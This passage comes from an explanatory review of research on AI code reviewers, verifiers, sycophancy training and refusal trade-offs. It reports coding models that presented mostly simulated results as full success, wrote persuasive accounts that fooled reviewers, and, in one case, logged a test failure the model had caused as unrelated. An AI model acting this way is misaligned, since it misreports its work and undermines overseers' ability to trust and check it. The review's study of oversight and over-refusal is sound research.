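In another test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had to choose the one that worked. An early version of the critic, which did not use the search, gave them no significant help.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. OpenAI uses it as an everyday tool and as a safeguard against AI systems that write harmful code by accident or on purpose. OpenAI put precision ahead of recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs, because it expected developers to bypass a reviewer that raised too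 many false alarms.

OpenAI wants each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × A

Here p is the probability that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and A is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

p > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching the bug saves an hour. The comment is worthwhile if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save ten hours, a chance of just over 3% is enough. A reviewer should therefore need less evidence to report a possible security hole than a possible spelling mistake. Even a correct comment about a spelling mistake in somebody's private notes may not be worth the time it takes to read.

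To measure false alarms, OpenAI had people rate its AI code reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the rest of the code and run it, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The extra access let it check, for instance, whether another part of the program already handled a case that looked like a bug. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. Telling the model to report as much as possible, instead of only the most critical bugs, raised recall but lowered precision.

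Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use for thinking. Even with a small budget, it found a large share of the serious bugs that people had previously confirmed. They report that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. This result is less certain because the test included only known bugs and, as they acknowledge, could not show whether a new finding was right. A small budget hurt performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people.

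Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These figures measure precision only roughly, since an author may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment, or ignore a correct one. They don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

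OpenAI prefers the opposite balance when a model checks code during the training of other models. The checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms are acceptable because they don't take up a developer's attention. The checker can also see extra information about the task, so it needs to guess less about what the programmer wanted. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

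### Asking for more bugs

Developers can also ask an ordinary model to look harder for bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CR-Bench* on real bugs from open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and checked that a reviewer could reasonably have noticed it there. Their main results cover 174 pull requests that they also verified by hand.

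One study compared two ways of prompting the same models, with no extra training. A single-pass agent reviewed the code changes once. A Reflexion agent, named after an earlier method of self-criticism, reviewed them and then went back over its review with instructions to find bugs it had missed and refine its comments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

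| Model | Agent | Recall | Precision | Usefulness | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 | about 220 |
| GPT-5.2 | Reflexion | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 | about 380 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 | about 230 |
| GPT-5-mini | Reflexion | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 | about 790 |

Precision is so low because it counts only comments that identify the one known bug. Usefulness is the share of comments that identify the bug or make another valid suggestion, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the number of those comments divided by the noise. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

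With a more thorough search, GPT-5.2 produced about 16 more noise comments for each additional bug it found, and GPT-5-mini produced about 35. GPT-5.2's ten additional bugs could be due to chance in a single run, but the increase in noise is too large to be explained that way. GPT-5.2's precision rose while its usefulness fell because the Reflexion agent wrote fewer comments in total and far fewer valid suggestions about things other than bugs.

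The two models differ in more than how readily they comment. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 found almost as many bugs as GPT-5-mini did with Reflexion, with little more than a quarter of the noise. GPT-5-mini could match the larger model's recall only by making many more unimportant comments.

Every pull request in this test contains a known bug. Most real pull requests presumably contain nothing as serious, so an agent that keeps looking until it finds something would probably do worse in ordinary use.

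### Reading the same code eight times

Another way to catch more bugs is to have a model review the code several times and reject it if any review finds a serious fault. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how this affects the rates of missed faults and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python problems, and Dong kept those that passed the tests the model had been shown. Of these, 110 failed a larger set of hidden tests and counted as defective. Dong compared them with 150 that passed. The auditors were general-purpose models given written rules but not the hidden tests.

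| Auditor | Readings | Defective programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with an added rule | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Three models combined | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

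(The 4.5% is calculated from a ratio that Dong gives for the gains in the two rates.)

Eight readings caught nearly three times as many defective programs as one reading. The extra readings made the system more likely to reject code, but d′, which measures how well it tells defective code from correct code, hardly changed. About one solution in nine was defective. At that rate, in a set of 1,020 solutions (110 defective and 910 correct), the seven extra readings would catch about 21 more defective solutions and reject about 105 more correct ones, or five for each extra catch. The eighth reading still raised recall by 1.9 percentage points, so Dong did not find a point where further readings stopped raising recall.

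Combining three models raised recall to 48.2% but more than doubled the false-alarm rate. One of the three gave almost the same verdict every time, so the 20 readings provided less information than 20 independent readings would have.

Using a different model helped more. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective programs than GPT-5.6 Terra, with almost no difference in false alarms. The interval for that gain is wide, from 2.9 to 21.3 points, but in this case one error rate seems to have improved without the other getting worse.

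Under the added rule in the table, the auditor had to find what the visible tests did not cover. The rule doubled recall and more than doubled false alarms, mostly by lowering the auditor's threshold for flagging a problem. After the model that wrote the code revised it once in response to the audit, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the rule, but this difference could be due to chance.

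The low values of d′ reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the auditors' ability. The defective programs had already passed one set of tests, so their bugs were hard to find. The first three models missed 57 of these bugs in every reading. Two model raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the task description did not settle the answer the hidden tests expected. An auditor can hardly report that a program violates an unstated requirement. These ratings are weak evidence, however, because no person checked them and one of the raters was the AI agent that designed and ran the study under Dong's direction.

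Some apparent false alarms may also be right. Dong audited the 150 correct programs again and examined the 20 that the auditor rejected. Two gave a different result from the reference solution on an input that the auditor's comments named but the hidden tests did not cover. Nine matched the reference solution on the named input, and the comments on the other nine gave no usable input. In a separate test on scientific reports, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong's set-up had accidentally introduced.

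The description of the task can matter as much as the number of readings. In a test on scientific programming, each program carried out one step of a larger problem. When the description opened with the whole problem, the auditor rejected 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description around the step, those rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. The auditor's threshold for rejecting a program rose, with c going from −0.82 to −0.12. The auditor may also have become better at telling defective programs from correct ones, since d′ rose from 0.67 to 0.97 and the new description removed a misunderstanding unrelated to bugs.

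### Training on successes and failures

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model to judge the work of coding agents and published both error rates before and after each training stage, whereas none of Dong's comparisons involves training. The model reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a software issue, including its edits and the output of its commands, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Unit tests provide the right answer.

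They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that already reasons before it answers. They first fine-tuned it on 10,390 attempts with explanations. GPT-5.5 wrote each explanation after comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for anything else. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so a model that rejected everything would get an average reward of zero. The table covers 43,445 attempts at issues that were not in the training data.

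| Stage | Failed attempts rejected | Successful attempts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.54 | 2.97 |
| After fine-tuning | 62% | 33% | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64% | 15% | 1.41 | 0.34 |

The original model almost never rejected an attempt. Fine-tuning moved its threshold by nearly three standard deviations, but it is uncertain whether discrimination also improved, because the original model's d′ was estimated from only 68 rejections. The fine-tuned model was right 66% of the time, about as often as a model that accepted everything, since two-thirds of the attempts were successful. Reinforcement learning then cut false alarms by more than half without reducing detections, which a change in threshold alone could not do.

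Xue and colleagues got a similar result for refusals, where reinforcement learning with an automatic rule also improved discrimination. But Hu and Chong's verifier still misses more than a third of the failures. On one of its three groups of test issues, it is right 62% of the time, while accepting every attempt would be right 68% of the time. All the attempts came from the same coding agent, so the verifier could do worse on another agent's mistakes.

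### What a comment costs

CodeRabbit is a commercial tool that comments automatically on pull requests. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its reviews that developers in 239 repositories had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed 7.3%. Most of the rejected suggestions were false alarms, redundant or out of scope, or conflicted with what the developers intended or how they normally wrote code. The acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with the 52.7% at OpenAI, because OpenAI's figure counts changes to the code and includes comments that got no reply.

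Developers spend time checking even the comments they reject. The greater harm comes if they stop reading, because they then miss the real bugs reported in later comments. Pereira and colleagues report that engineers who use CodeRabbit and Google's Gemini Code Assist find that noise hurts productivity and discourages them from using such tools. None of these studies measured how many comments developers skip, but the results from CR-Bench show that a little skipping could cancel a noisier agent's advantage. GPT-5.2 found 57 bugs with Reflexion and 47 in a single pass. If developers read every comment from the quieter single-pass agent, the Reflexion agent helps them find more bugs only if they read more than 82% of its comments.

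Some developers now have another AI agent act on the review comments, which saves their attention but may damage code that was already correct. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third tried to fix what the reviewer found. Overall, the review and repair made no statistically significant difference to the test scores. In one case, the reviewer found a problem that had caused a hidden test to fail, and every version of the fixing agent repaired it.

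Imbue, an AI company, also ran the reviewer on 15 solutions that already passed all their tests. The reviewer commented on eight. Six comments asked for more tests, and two raised a real issue or a possible edge case, so Imbue considers the comments legitimate. But one of the eight solutions got worse after the fixing agent acted on its comment. In a similar case, Claude Opus had correctly repaired a web browser's colour handling, and the reviewer asked for tests of the new code. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which the reviewer had not asked for. An existing test then failed. Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

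OpenAI's formula counts a correct comment as a benefit, but in this case acting on a reasonable comment did harm. The risk depended on which model acted on the comments and how much the reviewer wrote. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when given the full comments and 19 when given only a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9 respectively. On one task, Sonnet followed the summary without breaking anything, but with the full comments it restructured eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 to 8 out of 17. Allowing Sonnet to skip fixes it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst failures. These experiments are small, and one damaged solution out of eight doesn't give a reliable rate.

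### Cheating that reviewers miss

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes AI reviewers that miss problems. The author used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects and often had separate copies review the work. On very hard tasks that were difficult to check, the models often cheated, for example by presenting mostly simulated results as a full success. Reviewers were much more likely to catch the cheating if their instructions told them to look for it and what kind to look for.

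In one case, the author asked a model to merge several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach got its good results by blatant cheating, and the model didn't clearly point this out. When the author asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it. The model evidently had the evidence it needed, so the failure was in its reporting, and a lower threshold for reporting problems could have prevented it.

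Other failures are harder to fix in this way. The models that cheated sometimes wrote such persuasive accounts of their work that reviewers believed them, occasionally even when the reviewers were looking for that exact kind of cheating. Such accounts reduce discrimination because they make bad work look good. They don't always have this effect, since the overseers that Chen and colleagues tested became more suspicious when an assistant gave a long and confident record of its checks.

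These are one person's observations from unusually hard tasks. The reviewers were also general-purpose models with instructions, as were Dong's auditors and both agents in CR-Bench. CodeRabbit and the reviewers in Imbue's experiments are ordinary review tools. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help people supervise other models and trained its later reviewer for both oversight and everyday use, while Hu and Chong trained theirs to judge coding agents. Nobody compared any of these reviewers with a copy that lacked general safety training, so neither the noise that developers complain about nor the missed cheating can be attributed to it.

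Telling reviewers to look for cheating may also increase false alarms, which the author did not measure. Models sometimes took a request to look for issues as a hint that there were some. In one case, a model repeatedly asked where the problem was when there wasn't one.

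## Training models not to give in to users who are wrong

A model can find a mistake where there is none when a user expresses doubt, just as it can when asked to look for bugs. Sycophancy here means giving in to a user's mistaken claim. The word also covers flattery and excessive validation, such as the leniency that Zhang and colleagues produced by rewarding a model based on users' feelings.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I think it's Sydney. Are you sure?" If the model switches to Sydney, that is a miss, because it let the user's mistake pass. Now suppose the model had answered Sydney and the user had replied, "I think it's Canberra. Are you sure?" If the model insists on Sydney, that is a false alarm, because it rejected a valid correction. The two replies have the same form and offer no evidence, so the model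 can tell which is right only by knowing or working out the answer.

### Teaching a model to disagree

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, measured both misses and false alarms in three small open models. They tested for misses with questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They tested for false alarms with 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly, in which the user suggested the right answer and added "I am not sure".

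One method in the comparison was plain fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with incorrect claims. The fine-tuned models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of true corrections. The table shows two of the three models. Without any suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.7% of the questions correctly and Mistral-7B answered 48.4%.

| Method | Qwen2.5: correct despite a false suggestion | Qwen2.5: true corrections accepted | Mistral: correct despite a false suggestion | Mistral: true corrections accepted |
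|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | not reported | 8.1% | not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% | 9.3% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer rewarded | 37.0% | 50.2% | 31.4% | 35.9% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% | 42.6% | 64.8% |

We can't be sure how much the fine-tuning lowered the models' acceptance of true corrections, because we don't have acceptance rates for the original models. The closest substitute is the rate with the step-by-step prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. With that prompt, the three models accepted 61% to 75% of true corrections, so the fine-tuning probably made them reject more true corrections.

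SMART is Beigi and colleagues' own method, and it trains the model's reasoning instead of its final reply. In the first stage, the model explores a tree of possible reasoning steps. At each point, it takes the likeliest first tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and writes out a step from each, so it explores more branches where it is less certain. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

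progress reward = U(before the step) − U(after the step)

U is the entropy of the answer distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. A step could also lower U by making the model more confident in a wrong answer, so a path earns a further reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model on these paths and rewards.

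SMART made fewer errors of both kinds than plain fine-tuning. A rough estimate of discrimination assumes that each trained version of Qwen2.5 would still answer 56.7% of the questions correctly without a suggestion. On that assumption, the fine-tuned version kept about 38% of its right answers when the user was wrong and rejected 53% of the corrections when the user was right, so its discrimination was worse than chance. SMART kept about 89% and rejected 20%, for a d′ of about 2.0. The two tests use different questions, so these values are approximate, but the gap between the methods is large.

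The result is surprising because SMART's training cases, as Beigi and colleagues describe them, all involve a user who is wrong or who challenges a correct answer. So a model could get the full reward for its final answers without ever accepting a correction. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still rejected about half or more of the true corrections. Rewarding the intermediate steps may have taught the model to check claims instead of dismissing them, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

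SMART's gains also depend partly on how the user words the challenge. LLaMA2's accuracy was 51.6% with the usual challenge, but 38.9% when the user said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". SMART lowered LLaMA2's and Qwen2.5's scores on tests of coding, knowledge and arithmetic by up to three percentage points.

### Unsupported pressure and real evidence

In the Canberra dialogue, neither version of the user offers a reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether models trained to resist unsupported pressure still respond to evidence. In their two-turn test, if the model first answers correctly, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" If the model first answers incorrectly, it receives a reference note that supports the right answer. They call abandoning the right answer "unsupported yielding"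 and correcting the wrong one "rational updating".

The test covered four open models, with questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and algebra. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when it saw evidence. When the same evidence began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, the model corrected 53.9%. The other three models also corrected fewer answers when the evidence was worded this way.

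Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of better and worse responses. One set taught it to keep right answers under pressure, another taught it to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the four datasets.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
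| True-or-false claims | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| True-or-false claims | Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| True-or-false claims | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Obscure facts | Pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Obscure facts | Evidence only | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Obscure facts | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On the true-or-false claims, training against pressure mostly made the model less likely to change its answers. It abandoned fewer right answers but also ignored far more evidence. On the obscure facts, the same training reduced both errors, and the combined training reduced them further. The exact starting rates for these test questions aren't published, but rates for a separate sample from the same dataset suggest that combined training made the model much better at telling bare assertions from evidence on obscure facts, raising d′ from about 0.2 to about 2.0.

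Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 the model also became less responsive to at least one of the two forms of evidence. With combined training, 7 of the 16 showed both gains and losses. Ma and colleagues conclude that the trade-off can persist even when developers train for both goals. However, they count changes of any size. One of the seven is Gemma-3-4B on the true-or-false claims, where yielding fell by 15.4 points and corrections from the reference note fell by 0.5 points.

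Training against pressure failed on Qwen3-8B, making it yield more often on all four datasets. Before training, the model had the lowest rate of yielding, at 17.1%.

### Shared components

Lu and colleagues explained why refusals spread to harmless prompts by showing that harmful and harmless prompts depend on the same parameters. Ma and colleagues offer a similar explanation for stubbornness. They searched each model for the attention heads and neurons that respond most to pressure and to evidence. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and neurons process it at each position. The researchers scored each head and neuron by how much it changed when the follow-up message arrived, multiplied by how strongly such a change affects the model's preference between the right and wrong answers.

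On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 highest-scoring neurons for pressure were also among the 50 highest-scoring for evidence, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

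These similarities probably overstate how much the two behaviours share. Ma and colleagues measured both shifts against a conversation with no follow-up message, so some of the shared change might result from adding any follow-up at all.

They also tried to separate the two behaviours by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. After they removed the part that the two patterns shared, the number of settings that improved responses to evidence without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, but most of the gains were tiny. The test used only 120 questions, and in Qwen3's single success, the model corrected about one more answer with each form of evidence, with no change in yielding.

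*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers identified 1,000 weights (individual parameters) that supported sycophancy in each of two open models and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the rate of giving in to users from 57.4% to 37.5%, with a similar drop when claims were worded differently. The model's reading, knowledge and coding scores stayed about the same. But it also accepted fewer corrections from sources the prompt described as reliable, even though the researchers hadn't used such cases to choose the weights.

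The models lost different amounts of useful updating. When the user asserted a wrong answer, the shift in Llama's log-odds towards it shrank by about 35%. When a reliable source asserted the right answer, the shift shrank by 53%, so Llama lost more of the useful response than of the harmful one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful response shrank by 42% and the useful one by 25%. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, 70% to 85% were the same. The two responses therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

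Shapira and colleagues interpret factual sycophancy as giving too much weight to an unsupported claim, and doubt that seeking the user's approval explains most of it. The four commercial models they tested followed false claims from experts and textbooks even more often than those from users. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference.

On this interpretation, a crude remedy would make the model less responsive to every source. The researchers tested this with system prompts that warned only about users' claims and, in the open models, also with steering. The more a remedy reduced acceptance of users' claims, the more it reduced acceptance of claims from reliable sources, with correlations of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. These correlations don't show that the two reductions were equally large, so a remedy could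 still have made a model somewhat more selective.

Testing a model only on users' claims doesn't show whether it relies more on credible sources than on users' assertions. Without further training, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers that users suggested and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus appears much less sycophantic on users' claims, but if the task is to distrust a user's bare assertion and trust a credible source, Sonnet separated the two better, with a d′ of about 1.3 compared with 0.2. Opus may have ignored some sources because they contradicted facts it had learned in training. The averages combine true and false claims, so they don't show how often this happened.

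### Room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that the link between giving in and accepting corrections depends on how long the model's reply can be. Lee had small open models answer multiple-choice questions without any reasoning, then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer.

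The table compares short and long replies to the same questions. MMLU covers many academic subjects and ARC covers school science. The calculations of d′ and c count every wrong answer that the model failed to correct as a rejected correction. In some of these cases the model may instead have switched from one wrong option to another, so d′ is probably a little too low.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | d′ | c |
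|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 0.22 | −1.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 0.93 | −0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 0.35 | −0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 0.97 | −0.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 | 0.35 | −0.78 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 | 0.43 | −0.64 |
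| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 1.00 | −1.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 1.79 | −0.90 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected many more wrong answers and abandoned right ones at similar or moderately higher rates. They became more willing to accept a correction and much better at telling when they needed one. OLMo-2 improved much less, and its accuracy gains could be due to chance.

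The challenge itself may not have caused the improvement, because the long reply was also the models' first chance to reason about the question, and Lee did not compare the challenge with a neutral request to think again. Either way, the models used the reasoning to tell right answers from wrong ones, which a change in threshold could not do.

Lee also tested whether one internal tendency drives both behaviours. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. If a single willingness to change answers were responsible, the same classifier should also predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies it did, even after Lee accounted for the model's confidence, but with long replies it added no predictive power beyond confidence. The internal activity came from before the reply in both cases, so the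 difference must come from the reasoning that followed.

In an earlier version of this analysis, Lee compared directions of internal activity, as Ma and colleagues did, and found a cosine similarity of 0.785. When Lee shuffled the labels, which should have destroyed any real relationship, the similarity was still between 0.6 and 0.9, so Lee withdrew the result. Ma and colleagues calculated their directions differently, but their similarities would be more convincing if they passed a similar check.

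In Lee's experiments, steering had the same problem as Shapira and colleagues' prompts. When Qwen3-4B had no room to reason, one steering setting cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then applied steering only where a classifier predicted that the model's first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9.

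Whether accepting more corrections is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and g is the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ag

Accuracy rises only if a, the model's initial accuracy, is below r/(r + g), where r is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers and g is the rate at which it abandons right ones. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, that limit is 76%, and the model started at 66%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, r would have to be more than 19 times as high as g. The formula assumes that the user challenges every answer. Real users presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes accepting corrections more worthwhile.

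These experiments suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed and is strongest when a method changes how readily a model gives in without helping it judge the claim. Shapira and colleagues told their models to return only an option letter, so unless the commercial models used hidden reasoning, the test conditions resembled those for Lee's short replies. SMART and some of Ma and colleagues' combined training reduced both errors.

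Letting a model reason isn't always enough, though. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, the prompt to think step by step did little or nothing to protect older models. When the user simply challenged a correct answer, LLaMA2's accuracy was 12.4% without the prompt and 8.1% with it. Lee's models were newer but still small, with at most eight billion parameters, and Lee used only one wording of the challenge. No experiment here tracks both errors during the training of a large commercial model.

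### Truthfulness and refusal

Goals that seem unrelated may also be linked because they rely on the same components of a model. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making Llama-3-8B more truthful weakened its refusals. They trained a small add-on that pushed the model towards false answers, then applied it in reverse. At a moderate strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4% to 20.2%, but the model also gave unsafe answers to 27.9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 0.8%. At the highest strength, those figures were 26.1% and 74.8%.

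Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to attention heads that contribute both to false answers and to refusals. Suppressing these heads makes the model more truthful but also less likely to refuse. When they disabled 20 of the shared heads in the original model, it answered many more harmful requests.

They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while blocking any parameter change that would alter the features they had linked to refusal. This model answered 0.58% of AdvBench's harmful requests unsafely, compared with 9.23% after plain fine-tuning, and was slightly more truthful than the original. Truthfulness and refusal share components, but this didn't force a choice between them. However, the method also used 200 harmful prompts, which may account for part of its advantage over plain fine-tuning. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they would not have detected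 whether the model had also become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

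## Making errors less costly in GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5

The harm from a model's errors depends on how bad each error is as well as how often errors occur. A false alarm hurts the user less if the model still helps with part of the request, and a missed problem does less harm if the answer leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give such partial help. Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, passing any request flagged by its safeguards to a weaker model.

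### Rewarding safe help

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could go wrong in o3, an earlier reasoning model. It gave full technical instructions for a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question. Such questions are dual-use: the same answer could help a display technician or somebody building a bomb, and the wording gives little evidence of which one is asking.

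Safe-completion training evaluates the answer instead of the user. First, a reasoning model generates examples. It reads a request and OpenAI's policy on that kind of content, then picks one of three responses: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. A judge model discards answers that break the policy. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn what the policy requires.

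Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline case. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. The table uses invented scores to show how the reward works for a dual-use question.

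| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

General guidance gets the highest reward here, whereas training that rewards only the right choice between complying and refusing doesn't encourage it. But the formula still allows a less safe response to get a higher reward than a safer one. If the full instructions were a borderline violation with a safety score of 0.7, their reward would be 0.7, more than that of the guidance, which broke no rules.

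OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable plan. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information.

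### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious groups, and graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gave safe answers more often than o3 in all three groups. The gain was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

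GPT-5 is also a more capable model with different training data, so the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer than refusal training did, and answers to the other two groups of prompts were about as safe under both methods. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

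The graders rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the smaller models, safe-completion training raised this rating by more than a point on malicious prompts. That gain is weak evidence about false alarms, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response that only educates the user about safety scores 2, so a model can gain a point by explaining refusals that were already correct. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts were small but statistically significant. They are better evidence about false alarms, because a model that had merely become more cautious should have become less helpful on benign prompts. Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness rather than the share of benign prompts refused, so we can't calculate d′ or c.

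OpenAI also graded how much harm the unsafe answers could do, on a separate test of 620 prompts about biological risks. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower this share just by giving many more mildly unsafe answers, but GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so the number of dangerous ones must have fallen too. In the smaller models, safe-completion training barely changed the rate of safe answers on these prompts, but it raised helpfulness by about half a point and made the remaining unsafe answers less severe.

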